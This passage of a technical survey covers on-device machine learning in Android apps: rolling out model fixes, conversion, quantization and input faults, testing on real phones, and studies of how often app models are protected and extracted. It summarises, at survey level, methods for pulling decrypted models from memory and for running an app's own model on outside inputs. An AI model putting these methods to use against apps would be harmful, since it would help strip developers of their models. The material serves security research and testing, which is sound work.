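The published code can also install an incomplete model. The command splits the model into pieces of 1,258 million bytes, and the code joins only the first two, which hold 2,517 million. A file of 2,583 million bytes would therefore lose its third piece, of 66 million. Since the app does not check the result against a hash, it would report the truncated model as installed.

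An update repeats most of this work. The app deleted its packs after joining them, so Google Play presumably has no old files to patch and must send all 2.6 GB again. The download needs the user's consent if the phone is not on Wi-Fi. In the test it started only while the app was open on screen, so a keyboard, which runs in the background of other apps, could not request it. The code then deletes the old model before joining the new one, so the phone cannot go back if the new model is worse. AICore keeps the old model in case it is needed.

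The joined file also has the same name in every version. If the updated app checks only that a file with this name exists, it will find the old model and never request the new one. Including a version number in the name prevents this.

Assume again that phones install the new app at the rate above. Assume also that one in five of them never completes the model download, for lack of space, Wi-Fi or the user's attention, and that the others complete it on the same day. To the nearest ten thousand phones:

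| Days after release | Old app and flawed model | New app, new model not installed | New app and new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 30 | 90,000 | 180,000 | 730,000 |
| 90 | 50,000 | 190,000 | 760,000 |

After three months, nearly a quarter of the phones lack the corrected model, but the developer can stop most of them from using the flawed one. The new app can refuse to load the old file and either switch the feature off or, if users have agreed, send their questions to a server. This needs only a small amount of code, which arrives with the app update and reduces the number of phones giving dangerous answers from 240,000 to 50,000 without waiting for the large download. The developer could also release this change first, as an emergency update, while still retraining the model.

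The developer cannot reach the last 50,000 phones unless the old version already contains a way to force an update or turn the feature off remotely. Including a remote switch in the first release is much easier than managing without one later.

If the app used Gemini Nano instead, the developer could not correct the model. Google would have to publish a new version, or perhaps a new adapter, for each generation of Gemini Nano that has the fault, and AICore would install it in the background. Google does not give a timetable for reaching every phone. In the meantime, the developer could change the prompt, block the affected questions or switch to a cloud model. Each would need either an app update or a remote switch already in place.

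## Checking that a model works on real phones

A developer usually measures a model's accuracy on a computer, before converting the model to run on phones. The phone runs the converted file in a different framework, on input the app has prepared, and often on a chip the developer never tested. Any of these changes can reduce accuracy, and many do so without an error message.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021) collected 304 deployment faults for *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications*. The faults came from 287 posts on Stack Overflow and GitHub, where developers ask for help. They included only posts about TensorFlow Lite or Core ML, Apple's counterpart, that described a fault and had a solution. Two researchers labelled the symptom and the fix in each post, and a third settled disagreements.

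| Stage at which the fault showed | Faults | Share | Most common symptom | A frequent fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting the model | 147 | 48.4% | The converter does not support an operation (46) | Reinstall the framework or change its version (45) |
| Building the model into the app | 38 | 12.5% | The build cannot find a library it needs (13) | Correct the build settings (10) |
| Preparing the input | 7 | 2.3% | None stands out | None stands out |
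| Running the model | 110 | 36.2% | Wrong results without an error (39) | Correct the code that prepares the input or reads the output (26) |
| Retraining the model on the phone | 2 | 0.7% | None stands out | None stands out |

A fault can appear long after the mistake that caused it, so the stage listed in the table isn't always where the mistake was made. The sample also favours faults that are easy to notice, because developers only ask for help with faults they have noticed. Most conversion faults stop the developer with an error message. The 39 cases of wrong results without an error are 13% of the total, but their share is probably much higher among faults that survive into published apps.

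### Conversion

A converter rewrites each of the model's operations in a form that the phone's framework can run. The frameworks for phones were younger than those for training and covered fewer operations, which explains the 46 cases in which the converter failed. Many developers fixed the error by upgrading to a newer version. Others replaced the operation, deleted it, or moved it out of the model into the app's own code. Moving it into the app gives the developer new code to test.

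Other developers tried to convert a network still set up for training, which contains operations that a phone never needs and a converter may not recognise. One developer took an object detector from GitHub without knowing its details, and named an input that the model didn't have. In six cases the conversion seemed to succeed, but the new file was not what the developer expected. For example, the number, shape or format of its inputs or outputs had changed.

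Converting a model to run on a phone can change some of its answers, even when the conversion is done correctly. In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) tested well-known image classifiers on two Pixel phones with a tool that records what happens at each layer and compares it with a correct run on a computer. Conversion without quantization lowered accuracy by 1 to 2%, because the phone does not carry out every operation in exactly the same way.

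### Quantization

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives the formula that links a quantized model's 8-bit integers to the 32-bit numbers they replace:

real value = scale × (integer − zero point)

The scale is the size of one step, and the zero point is the integer that stands for the real value 0. An 8-bit integer can take 256 values, from −128 to 127, with 255 steps between them. Suppose the numbers in a layer range from −1 to 1, with a zero point of 0:

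- scale: 2 / 255 = 0.0078;
- largest rounding error: half a step, or 0.0039;
- storing the number 0.5: 0.5 / 0.00784 = 63.75, which rounds to 64 and comes back as 0.502.

The zero point matters when a layer's values aren't centered on zero. If a layer produces only numbers from 0 to 2, a zero point of −128 spreads all 256 integers over that range, and the scale stays at 0.0078. With a zero point of 0, the negative integers would go unused, and the scale would be twice as large.

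Errors this small do little harm in most networks. Larger errors arise when the scale doesn't suit the numbers. The converter chooses the scale by running sample inputs through the network and recording the smallest and largest value at each point. If one unusual picture produces a value of 10, the range becomes −1 to 10 and the scale 0.043, which leaves only about 46 steps for the ordinary numbers between −1 and 1. If the sample is too small or too uniform, the range is too narrow, and values above it in real use all become 127.

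The weights have a similar problem when all the filters in a layer share one scale. If one filter has weights up to 1 and another has weights no larger than 0.003, a shared scale of 0.0078 rounds every weight in the second filter to zero, and its output no longer depends on the picture. Google's specification therefore allows a separate scale for each filter.

In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, quantization that worked properly changed the accuracy of four classifiers by up to 3% in either direction, but the accuracy of MobileNet v2 and v3 fell to 0%. TensorFlow Lite can do the same arithmetic with simple, slow code meant for debugging or with fast code meant for released apps. MobileNet v2 worked with the slow code and failed with the fast code. Its error jumped at the second layer, which suggested a bug in the fast code for one type of convolution. MobileNet v3 failed with both, and its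 error peaked at the averaging layers. The team reported these bugs, which TensorFlow's developers had not known about. An app with either model would have installed and run normally but returned useless answers.

Language models need stronger compression and lose more accuracy. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, describe a system that picks a language model for a device and then tests it on that device. They compressed a model with 1.7 billion weights from 16 bits to 4 using three methods. Its score on easy science questions fell from 71.0% to between 62.7% and 65.3%. With only 300 questions, each score is uncertain by about 5 points, so the test shows a loss but can't rank the methods.

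The loss also depends on how the developer makes the file. The team used a few passages of ordinary text to find which weights matter most and protect them. With this step, the 4-bit file's next-word predictions differed from the 16-bit model's by less than a third as much as they did without it, at the same file size.

### Input preparation

MobileNet expects each colour value of a pixel as a number from −1 to 1, whereas image files and cameras usually supply whole numbers from 0 to 255. The app has to convert them:

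value = pixel / 127.5 − 1

Pixel values are rescaled so that black (0) becomes −1 and white (255) becomes 1. Training software often does this without showing it, and the app developer may not know about it. If the app leaves this step out, the model's inputs are up to 255 times too large, and none is negative. The first layer multiplies them by the same weights, so its outputs are also far too large, and later layers receive numbers unlike any they received in training.

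A quantized model fails in a different way, because its input cannot hold a number above 1. The outcome depends on the exact mistake. The app may put the raw pixels through the quantization formula, or it may copy the raw bytes straight into the model's input. With a scale of 0.0078 and a zero point of 0, the model receives these values:

| Pixel | Correct value | Raw pixel put through the formula | Raw byte copied |
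|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −0.22 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 1.00 | −0.44 |
| 255 (white) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

With the formula, almost every pixel turns white. With copied bytes, pixel values above 127 become negative, so 127 represents white in the model's input but 128 represents black. In both cases the input has the right size and format, so the framework accepts it and the model returns scores as usual.

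Qiu and colleagues measured four milder mistakes, one at a time, on image classifiers:

| Mistake | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shrinking the picture by a different method than in training | 1–3% |
| Swapping the red and blue values | 7–19% |
| Supplying values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | Up to 20% |
| Turning the picture by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

Scaling pixel values to the wrong range of 0 to 1 makes a picture look washed out, but the model still recognises many objects in it, so a developer who tries the app on a few photos may well notice nothing. The drop in accuracy also depends on the task. Object detectors lost at most 4% from swapped colours or the wrong range, while speech models did much worse when the sound was wrongly scaled.

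These results fit the help posts. Of the 39 cases in which a model gave wrong results without an error, developers solved 19 by correcting the code that prepares the input or reads the output. Chen and colleagues list seven faults under input preparation, which is therefore a serious undercount. They suggest this is because developers who can't read a camera image seldom mention deep learning when they ask for help.

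The phone's own software can also change the input. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) reports a test that ran the same stored photos through one app on five phones. Results from the Huawei and Xiaomi phones matched each other but differed slightly from those on the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones, which gave an instability of 0.64%. The two groups had decoded the JPEG files into slightly different pixels. With PNG files, which lose no detail in storage, all five phones gave the same results.

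### Framework version

Changing the framework's version was the most common fix for conversion faults, but the error message did not always make this clear. One developer got an error about the shape of the model's input. Everyone who replied suggested correcting the shape, which didn't help, and the developer solved the problem by upgrading TensorFlow. Another developer got no error, but the model's results were worse after conversion because of a faulty function in TensorFlow 1.10. Version 1.11 fixed it.

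Chen and colleagues left out posts about bugs in the frameworks, so their figures understate how often these bugs cause problems. Frameworks for language models are newer, and probably no more reliable. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) covers 929 bugs in the software that runs such models. An app developer can do little about a framework bug except switch to another version of the framework or avoid the operation that triggers it.

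A test result holds only for the software version that the tester used. An app tested in March may be running different code by June if it relies on the shared copy of TensorFlow Lite in Google Play services.

### Processor

Chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, which can change the last digits of a result. This is usually harmless, but it occasionally changes a model's answer in a borderline case. Google allows hardware makers to deviate slightly from its specification and does not firmly guarantee that a model will behave identically on every device. Sometimes a chip's code also contains a bug. Qiu and colleagues mention a large social media company whose quantized networks failed on particular chips.

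Shekar and colleagues tested the same 8-bit language model file, with 0.8 billion weights, on a POCO F6 phone and on a server, using 180 items in general knowledge, science, arithmetic and programming. They set the model always to choose its most likely next word, which removes random sampling from the answers. The phone and server both passed or both failed 171 items. The phone got 70 items right and the server 73, so the server was right on six of the other nine and the phone on three, a split that could easily arise by chance.

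This result is reassuring about the processor but is little evidence that the model works well. Both machines ran the same compressed file, so comparing them can't show whether quantization damaged the model. A score of 70 out of 180 is also low, even if the phone reproduces it accurately.

The choice of processor within a phone also matters. Developers can pass a model to the graphics chip, or use NNAPI, an Android interface that hands work to whatever special hardware the phone has. Almeida and colleagues compared these options on a board with a Qualcomm chip:

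- Qualcomm's own software ran models 5.72 times as fast on the signal processor as on the CPU, with about a twentieth of the energy;
- NNAPI seems to have run at about half the speed of the ordinary CPU code, perhaps because of poor drivers from the chip maker.

The first comparison is not quite fair because the signal processor used 8-bit numbers and the CPU used 32-bit ones, and the team had no labelled data to check whether the answers got worse. They found NNAPI in 71 apps. Three apps shipped models for Qualcomm's software to every phone, including those with other chips.

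### Speed, heat and battery

Almeida and colleagues also timed the models they had recovered from apps. Samsung's mid-range A70 took 1.51 times as long as its expensive S21, and the cheap A20 took 3.4 times as long. Across three generations of Qualcomm chips, the average time per run fell from 76 to 58 to 35 milliseconds. An app that processes video at 15 frames a second has 67 milliseconds for each frame. A model that needs 35 milliseconds on the S21 would need about 119 on the A20, which could handle only eight frames a second.

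The number of operations in a model was a poor guide to its speed, and the relation between them varied by phone. Even two devices with the same chip ran at different speeds. Using more processor cores didn't reliably make a model faster. The A20 and the S21 were fastest with four threads (parallel streams of work) and the A70 with two, while eight threads slowed all three. So a tester has to time the model on each type of phone.

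Newer chips reduced battery use much less than they improved speed, because they draw more power. The team estimated the battery use of three common tasks. On the newest chip, typing 275 words with word prediction used 0.1 milliampere-hours (mAh), which is negligible in a 4,000 mAh battery. Separating a person from the background during an hour of video calling used 1,063 mAh on average, or 27% of the battery. The median was 456 mAh, and the heaviest model used 3,291 mAh. From the oldest chip to the newest, average battery use for the video task fell by only 13%, while the average time per run in the speed test fell by more than half. A developer who wants to save battery therefore has to choose a lighter model.

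For language models too, energy use seems to depend most on the choice of model. For *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues ran eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra and read the energy use from Android's battery interface. They compared two 4-bit formats, one of which preserves important weights more accurately and makes smaller files, but it saved hardly any energy. A model with 7 billion weights, which uses only some of them for each word, needed about as much energy as an ordinary model with 1 to 2 billion. Since both formats had 4 bits, the study doesn't show whether going from 16 bits to 4 saves energy.

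Phones also slow down as they warm up. In the 180-item test, writing speed fell from 31.2 to 21.4 tokens (words or parts of words) per second as the battery warmed from 33 to 43 °C, though part of that drop came from later tasks needing longer answers. In a cleaner comparison, which ran the same prompts with the same settings twice in one session, speed fell 41%, from 26.0 to 15.4 tokens per second. Long conversations slow the phone as well. With about 1,200 tokens of earlier text, it wrote at 82% of its normal speed and took about 18 seconds to produce the first word.

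Heat can also distort test results. When Shekar and colleagues tested their settings one after another, adding some extra threads seemed to make the phone process prompts 11 to 18% faster. When they alternated each setting with the default, so that warming affected both equally, the difference shrank to less than 2%. All these figures come from one phone, and other phones may handle heat better or worse.

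### Memory

A model that fits in memory on a test phone may not fit on a user's phone, where other apps are also using memory, so checking the phone's total memory is not enough. The POCO F6 has 8 GB, but with other apps open it had only 2.7 to 2.9 GB free. A language model that needed about 2.5 GB would just have fitted, but its app also reserved 0.45 GB for the system and so did not load the model.

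Checking memory before loading a model is worthwhile. The team tested its memory estimates on a server that imitated eight devices with strict memory limits. All 17 combinations of model and device that the system had marked as fitting loaded, but five of the eight marked as tight failed. The server could not imitate heat or the way a phone shares memory between apps, so the test is better evidence for the arithmetic than for how models behave on real phones. The team also reports that an early attempt to run a model with 7 billion weights left a Samsung phone permanently broken. They did not repeat the attempt, so the cause is uncertain.

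Memory can limit one processor on a phone but not another. A developer in Chen and colleagues' sample found that an iPhone's graphics chip could not handle a long input, and solved the problem by running the model on the CPU, which was presumably slower.

### When the output is text

An image classifier always returns a list of numbers in the same format, whereas a language model can return any text, and the app must handle it. *Less Is More* documents this problem in unusual detail, analysing all 204 changes made to the word game Palabrita over five days in April 2026. At first the model had to generate each puzzle's word, category, difficulty level and five hints. By the end it wrote only three hints for a word that the app supplied.

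Words of the wrong length, which made up 30 to 50% of the words in early tests, were the main reason for this retreat. The developer rewrote the instructions several times, added an example of a word that the game would reject, and told the model why its last answer had failed. The rate fell to 10–15%, which was still too high. Supplying words from a checked list brought it to zero. The extra formatting marks still appeared around 20 to 30% of answers, so the app tries several ways of reading each one.

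Asking for less also made each answer more likely to be usable. The paper illustrates this with an assumed chance of 85% that any one part of the answer is correct, independently of the others:

- seven parts: 0.85⁷ = 32% of answers are entirely correct;
- two parts: 0.85² = 72%.

Speed was the other reason. On a Pixel 7 Pro, one attempt at a full puzzle took 5 to 7 seconds. The app needed seven puzzles before the first game, and each took 2.5 attempts on average, so the wait was 88 to 123 seconds. Three hints for a given word take one or two seconds.

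The smaller model began to repeat itself after about three puzzles in one session, and the larger one after five to seven, so the app now starts a new session after every five. A test with a single question per session would have missed the repetition. If the model fails completely, the app shows stock hints, such as the number of letters, and the game continues. The error rates come from one developer's observations, not a controlled experiment, but the developer did record faults that general tests of language models are unlikely to reveal.

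### What users complain about

Li and colleagues collected reviews of AI apps on Google Play and kept those that mentioned AI technology. They used a language model to sort the reviews into positive (68.4%) and negative (31.6%), then read the negative ones to find the reasons:

| Reason | Share of negative reviews |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 22.6% |
| Incomplete functions | 17.7% |
| Crashes and errors | 16.1% |
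| Dependence on an outside library | 14.5% |
| Lack of personal features | 9.7% |
| Missing key features | 8.1% |
| Slowness | 4.8% |
| Confusing screens | 1.6% |
| Other | 4.7% |

Users complain most often about accuracy, such as an app labelling a hamburger as a hot dog or a door as a refrigerator. But crashes and missing libraries together make up 30.6% of complaints, and both are faults in the app rather than the model. Several users couldn't run an app at all because it required a separate program, OpenCV Manager, that they couldn't find in the app store.

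The order of the reasons is uncertain. The percentages match a total of 62 negative reviews, which would mean 14 about accuracy and 10 about crashes. With so few reviews, the true share for accuracy could be anywhere from about 12% to 33%. The keyword search would also miss complaints that use no technical term, such as a review saying only that the app "never reads my card". The low figure for slowness may partly reflect users who delete a slow app without reviewing it. Developers can use reviews to decide what to investigate, but not to measure how often a model fails.

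### Testing the shipped file

A tester should start from the package that users will install. If the app downloads the model after installation, the tester should let it do so and then copy the file from the phone. Comparing hashes shows whether this is the same file that passed earlier tests. The file also records the size and number format of the model's input and, if the model is quantized, the scale and zero point. The tester can check these against the app's code.

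The next step is to run one set of labelled examples through several versions of the model, changing one thing at a time:

| Compare | With | A difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| The original model on a computer | The converted model, still at 32 bits | Conversion |
| The converted model at 32 bits | The shipped 8-bit file, with the slow reference code | Quantization |
| The shipped file with the slow code | The shipped file with the fast code, on each phone | The framework's fast code or the chip |
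| Input prepared by the training software | Input prepared by the app from the same picture | Input preparation |

Comparing answers one by one is better than comparing overall accuracy. With 1,000 pictures and an accuracy of 70%, the measured figure is uncertain by almost 3 points, so a fault that makes 1% of answers wrong could go unnoticed. Comparing the two sets of answers picture by picture shows those ten changes directly. The set also needs to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one input in a hundred, the tester needs about 300 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the answers differ, the tester can record the output of every layer and look for the first layer where the difference jumps, as Qiu and colleagues did for MobileNet. For their quantized models, this took 14 to 70 seconds on the phone.

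The examples should include real camera pictures, taken upright and sideways, in the formats that the app accepts. The tester should break the results down by phone, lighting and the people in the pictures, because a good average can hide a group for whom the model often fails. Inputs that someone has altered on purpose need separate tests.

Testers should measure speed and memory on at least one cheap, one mid-range and one expensive phone, with other apps open. Each run should last as long as a real session, and testers should record the phone's temperature and report the speed when it is cool and when it is warm. They should do a separate run on each processor the app may choose, including the one it falls back on. Testing on an emulator is not enough. In the Palabrita project, the graphics processor option started normally on an emulator but failed when the model ran, because a library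 was missing.

For a language model, the tester should run sessions of realistic length and count how many answers the app can use after its own checks and retries. The tester should then make the model fail on purpose, by blocking its download or filling the memory, to see whether the feature still works without the model.

A researcher who has only the APK usually lacks the original model and the labelled data, so they can't do most of the checks in the first table row. They can still compare the slow code with the fast code, one phone with another, and the app's input code with what the model file expects. These comparisons can reveal that the model behaves differently on the phones people own, but not how accurate it is. Developers should repeat all the checks after any change to the framework, the input code or the model, including a new version of Gemini Nano.

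## Measuring how easily models can be taken from apps

A rival or an attacker who wants to copy a model can open the same app package that a tester examines. Researchers have measured how many developers try to prevent this and how often those attempts fail. The published shares of protected models and apps range from 0.25% to 73%, mostly because the surveys defined protection differently and looked at different apps.

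### Obfuscation, encryption and private formats

Obfuscating a model means removing the text that would help a person understand it, such as layer names. The weights don't change, and the framework can still run the model. For example, ncnn can store a model without any readable text. Sun and colleagues do not count this as protection, because a thief can use a model without understanding it.

Encrypting a model scrambles its file so that nobody can read it without a secret key. The app must decrypt the model before the framework can run it, which takes extra work on the phone. In 2018 Xu and colleagues knew of no framework that helped with encryption, so most developers who wanted it had to write their own encryption code.

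Some suppliers of commercial kits store their models in a private format that common frameworks cannot read. Xu and colleagues count such a model as encrypted, while Sun and colleagues count it as unprotected unless the file also looks scrambled. Ren, Zuo and colleagues, in *DeMistify* (2024), treat private formats as a separate category.

### The entropy test

Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so most surveys rely on a statistical test for encryption. A file is a sequence of bytes, and each byte has one of 256 values. The test counts how often each value occurs and calculates the file's entropy:

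H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

Here p(b) is the share of the file's bytes that have the value b, and the sum runs over all the values that occur. Three cases show the scale:

- every byte has the same value: H = 0;
- 16 values occur, all equally often: H = log₂ 16 = 4;
- all 256 values occur equally often: H = log₂ 256 = 8, the maximum.

Good encryption makes a file look random, so H is close to 8. A readable model contains text and many similar numbers, so some byte values are much more common than others. Sun and colleagues found that unencrypted models from one Chinese app store typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. They set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, the average score of the encrypted files in their sample, and later surveys adopted this threshold.

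The test can miss encrypted files and can mark unencrypted files as encrypted. Compressed files, like encrypted ones, score close to 8. Sun and colleagues removed the compressed files whose type they could recognise, but they could have missed unusual formats. They examined 23 Google Play apps that the test had marked as encrypted and found that two did not use encryption and one did not use machine learning.

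Encrypted files can also fail the test. A random file of n bytes scores on average about 184/n below 8, because the 256 byte values rarely occur equally often in a short random file. At 8 KB, the smallest size that Sun and colleagues considered, the average is 7.978, which is under the threshold. An encrypted file needs about 18 KB to pass. This affects few real models, since the smallest extracted model they list is 60 KB. Weak scrambling is probably a bigger problem. If a developer replaces every byte value with another fixed value, a framework can no longer read the file, but H stays the same because the same frequencies now belong to different values.

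To check the threshold, Li and colleagues tried to open 50 randomly chosen files that scored above it. None opened in a model viewer or loaded in its framework. This is good evidence that the files were not ordinary readable models, but files in a private format would also have failed these tests. They also found that most of the files they examined with scores around 7.8 were unencrypted, so a much lower threshold would have wrongly counted many files as encrypted.

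### How many developers protect their models

The table compares the surveys. The second column matters as much as the third because an app can contain several models and protect only some of them.

| Survey | What it counted | Encrypted | Protected only in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 120 models | 23 (19.2%), including unreadable formats | 24 (20.0%), by obfuscation |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 apps | 866 (59%) | Not counted |
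| Sun and colleagues | 6,522 models | 2,268 (35%) | Not counted |
| Li and colleagues | 204,830 models | 520 (0.25%) | Not counted |
| Ren and colleagues | 1,511 apps | 85 (5.6%) | 1,025 (67.8%), by a private format |
| Ren and colleagues | 15,435 models | 2% | 37%, by a private format |

Xu and colleagues report that 39.2% of models were obfuscated and 19.2% encrypted. They count every encrypted model as obfuscated too, so 39.2% is the share with any protection, and the other 73 models had none. The team could not read 78 of the 176 models it recovered. If all 78 count as encrypted under its broad definition, the encrypted share of recovered models rises to 44%.

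The best-known result, from Sun and colleagues, is that 41% of apps with machine learning (602 of 1,468) did not protect their models at all. The figure mostly reflects the Chinese stores, where 819 of 1,290 such apps (63%) used encryption. On Google Play only 47 of 178 did, so 74% were unprotected.

The difference seems to come largely from the kits that developers buy. More than 79% of apps using SenseTime's framework had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those using TensorFlow or ncnn. The paper puts the share of unprotected models at 77%, but its own counts (4,254 of 6,522) give 65%.

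Ren and colleagues show that the share of apps protecting their models depends heavily on what counts as protection. Of 1,511 popular Google Play apps collected in 2021, 6% protected their models if only encryption counts, and 73% did if private formats count as well.

### The 520 encrypted models

The lowest figure, 0.25%, needs checking, because the paper in which it appears seems to contradict it. Li and colleagues judged 520 models to be encrypted, and the text describes a collection of 23,466 models. The two possible readings differ by a factor of nine:

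- 520 / 0.0025 = 208,000 models, if the percentage is right;
- 520 / 23,466 = 2.2%, if the collection had 23,466 models.

In an earlier version of the paper, *AI-driven Mobile Apps* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2022), the 23,466 are apps, and the entropy test covers 204,830 models found inside apps. Since 520 is 0.25% of 204,830, the percentage is correct and the later version mislabelled the apps as models. The earlier version also confirms that the 0.7% figure for apps that shipped a renamed public model is a share of apps, 175 out of 23,466.

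The low share is still hard to compare with the 35% of models that Sun and colleagues found encrypted, although both teams used the same test. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to their larger and more varied sample. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but not lower, so the variety has to explain the gap. Most of Li and colleagues' models were in TensorFlow Lite's public format, whereas Sun and colleagues had many apps with SenseTime's kit. A search that recognises models by the usual file endings would also miss encrypted files with private names. If some of the 204,830 files were not models, the true share is higher still.

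For Google Play, the 2% of models that Ren and colleagues found encrypted is probably a better guide than either, though it describes apps from 2021. None of these surveys covers the large language models that apps now download.

### Extracting models that developers had encrypted

An app must decrypt an encrypted model before the framework can use it, and encryption no longer protects the model after that. Sun and colleagues therefore ran apps on their own phones and searched memory for the decrypted model. They deliberately kept the method simple.

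The paper's summary gives the result as 66% of the apps that protect their models. The team did not test all 866 of those apps, or anything close to that number:

- they selected 82 apps, 23 at random from Google Play and 59 from the Chinese stores, chosen for popular models and variety;
- they managed to use the machine-learning feature in 29 of them;
- they obtained a model from 18 of the 29.

Eighteen of 29 is 62%, not 66%. The 66% may come from dividing 19 by 29. The rows in the paper's breakdown by framework add up to 19 extracted models and 30 apps, perhaps because one app used two frameworks. With so few apps, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 77%.

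Most of the other 53 apps dropped out for reasons unrelated to encryption. Some would not install or crashed under observation. Many Chinese apps were for banking or loans and required a local bank account before they would scan a face or an identity card. The team allowed two hours for each app. These failures do not show that the models were safe, since an attacker with a local bank account could have met that requirement.

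Some developers took extra precautions without much benefit. One app encrypted both its model and the code that decrypted it. Another encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive, and encrypted the archive too. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the description of the inputs, so that a thief would not know what data to give it. Each app had to undo its protection to work, and the team recovered what the app had hidden. Most of the extracted models stayed readable in memory until the app had finished using them.

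Because apps reuse models, the extracted models exposed 347 of the 866 protected apps. That is 40%, slightly below the 43% that the paper reports.

### Combining the two rates

Combining the paper's rates gives an estimate of how many apps with machine learning were open to theft:

0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66 ≈ 0.80

The exposed apps are those with unprotected models, plus the share of protected apps from which a thief could still obtain the model. Together, these would make up about four in five apps.

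The calculation is valid only if the tested apps resemble the other protected apps, which is doubtful because the Chinese apps were not randomly selected and the team could test only apps whose features it could use. Banks and lenders, whose apps were the hardest to test, may also protect their models better than makers of camera filters. The calculation also depends on the entropy test having sorted the apps correctly, because a private format with low entropy counts as unprotected.

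The total varies less than the extraction rate. An extraction rate of 62% gives a total of 78%, while the ends of the range, 44% and 77%, give totals of 67% and 86%. The total cannot fall below 41%, because that share of apps had no encryption to overcome.

A more cautious estimate, without extrapolating from the tested apps, is 65%. It counts the 602 unprotected apps and the 347 that shared an extracted model, which make up 949 of the 1,468 apps. For Google Play alone, the method of the first calculation gives about 92%, but the extraction rate there is based on only 13 apps.

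So the evidence supports the claim that a person of moderate skill could have taken a model from at least two thirds of these apps around 2020, but not that the same is true of apps today. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models that developers have compiled into program code, still repeats the original figures of 41% and 66% without mentioning that the 66% comes from 29 apps.

### Using a model without opening its file

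A thief may be able to use an app's model without having the model file. Ren and colleagues built software that makes an app run its own model on inputs supplied by someone else. They began with 427,471 popular free apps from Google Play, identified 2,207 that seemed to use machine learning, and kept the 1,511 that they could install, run and confirm. The software obtained correct results from the models in 1,250 of these apps (82.7%). The team counted a result as correct only if it matched the app's own output for the same input.

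One example is a finance app that lets users log in with their faces. The app checks that its licence allows it to use the face recognition kit, loads the model, passes it a picture and reads the result. All the code for this is inside the app's package, so someone can call the same functions with a different picture and also get a result.

Encrypting the file does not prevent this, because the app must be able to decrypt its own model. The phone therefore holds the decryption code, along with the key or some means of fetching it. When someone calls the app's functions, the app decrypts the model, runs it and returns the result as it would for an ordinary user, so a thief never has to read the file. A licence check does not prevent this either, because the app carries a valid licence.

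The success rate varied with the type of protection:

| Models in the app | Apps tested | Apps whose models the software could use |
|---|---|---|
| Readable format | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |
| Private format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |

Ren and colleagues conclude that their method is highly resilient to protection. This is true of private formats but less clearly true of encryption, where the method failed more often than it succeeded. Factors other than encryption may explain this, since developers who encrypt their models may also write more complicated code around them or use different kits. The team examined 50 failures and traced most to the limits of their analysis software. In five cases the app had no model on the phone, and in two the team could not supply a suitable input, such as a heart recording.

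The 82.7% success rate excludes 696 of the 2,207 candidate apps, which crashed, contained garbled code or had no feature that the researcher could identify. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 57%. Some of them probably did not use machine learning, so the rate for all the apps that did lies between 57% and 82.7%.

This result does not replace the one from Sun and colleagues, because the thief gets something different. Extraction gives them the weights, which they can put into another product or train further, while running the app's code gives them only the model's answers, though as many as they like. Nine in ten of the apps that the software could use returned detailed numbers, such as the position of each facial feature. With enough of these answers, someone could train an imitation of the model.

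*Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) examines SafetyCore, an Android system service from Google that checks content on the phone. Its model could be recovered from the phone's storage without observing the service as it ran. The paper argues that encrypting the model, or downloading it afresh for each use, would not stop a person with full control of the phone from taking it. Stronger defences have to protect the model while it runs, which slows it down or requires special hardware.

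### What a stolen model costs

Sun and colleagues estimated how much a thief would save by taking a face recognition model instead of developing one:

- labelling 750,000 pictures at $0.012 each: $9,000;
- five engineers for a year at $145,000 each: $725,000;
- a year of data storage and one rented machine for training: $38,040;
- total: $772,040.

Salaries make up 94% of this, so the result depends almost entirely on team size and project length. With two engineers working for three months, the same labels and a quarter of the computing costs, the project would cost about $91,000. Higher labelling prices would raise the total. At $0.84 per item, the top of the paper's range, labelling the same pictures would cost $630,000 and the whole project about $1.4 million. The paper's claim of savings in the millions depends on expensive assumptions like this one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that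 the estimate is subjective and that companies with real cases would have better data.

The estimate is also wrong for many thieves, because someone who could have bought a licence saves its price, not the cost of building a model from scratch. Face++, a supplier of face recognition, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for offline use of its kit. A kit for locating facial features cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices, or $1 per device. A small developer is therefore more likely to save thousands of dollars than hundreds of thousands.

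The owner's loss is a separate amount that depends on how the copy is used. A copy costs the owner nothing directly if its user would never have paid, but the loss is much larger if a rival uses it to offer the same product at a lower price. SenseTime had revenue of $750 million in 2019 and more than 700 customers and partners, or roughly $1 million for each. Not all of that came from licences for phone apps, but losing even one large customer could cost more than developing a single model.

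The surveys contain little evidence of how often this happens. The closest evidence is the 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, some of which may have been legitimate. These cases suggest that copying a licence is easier than extracting a model. Developers often leave the licence file unprotected in the package, so a thief can copy it and use the supplier's kit without paying.

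Another possible harm is that a thief runs apps on a server and offers their models as a service, while the original developer pays to maintain them. More than 81% of the apps in the study by Sun and colleagues had models that someone could use directly, without working out an unusual input format. A copied model can also help an attacker find inputs that fool it, and *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) warns that this knowledge carries over to other devices.

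Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose apps had leaked models, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not known what a leak could lead to. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for hardware that could protect them. The only one of the five that already encrypted its models began work on stronger protection.

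### If the model is public anyway

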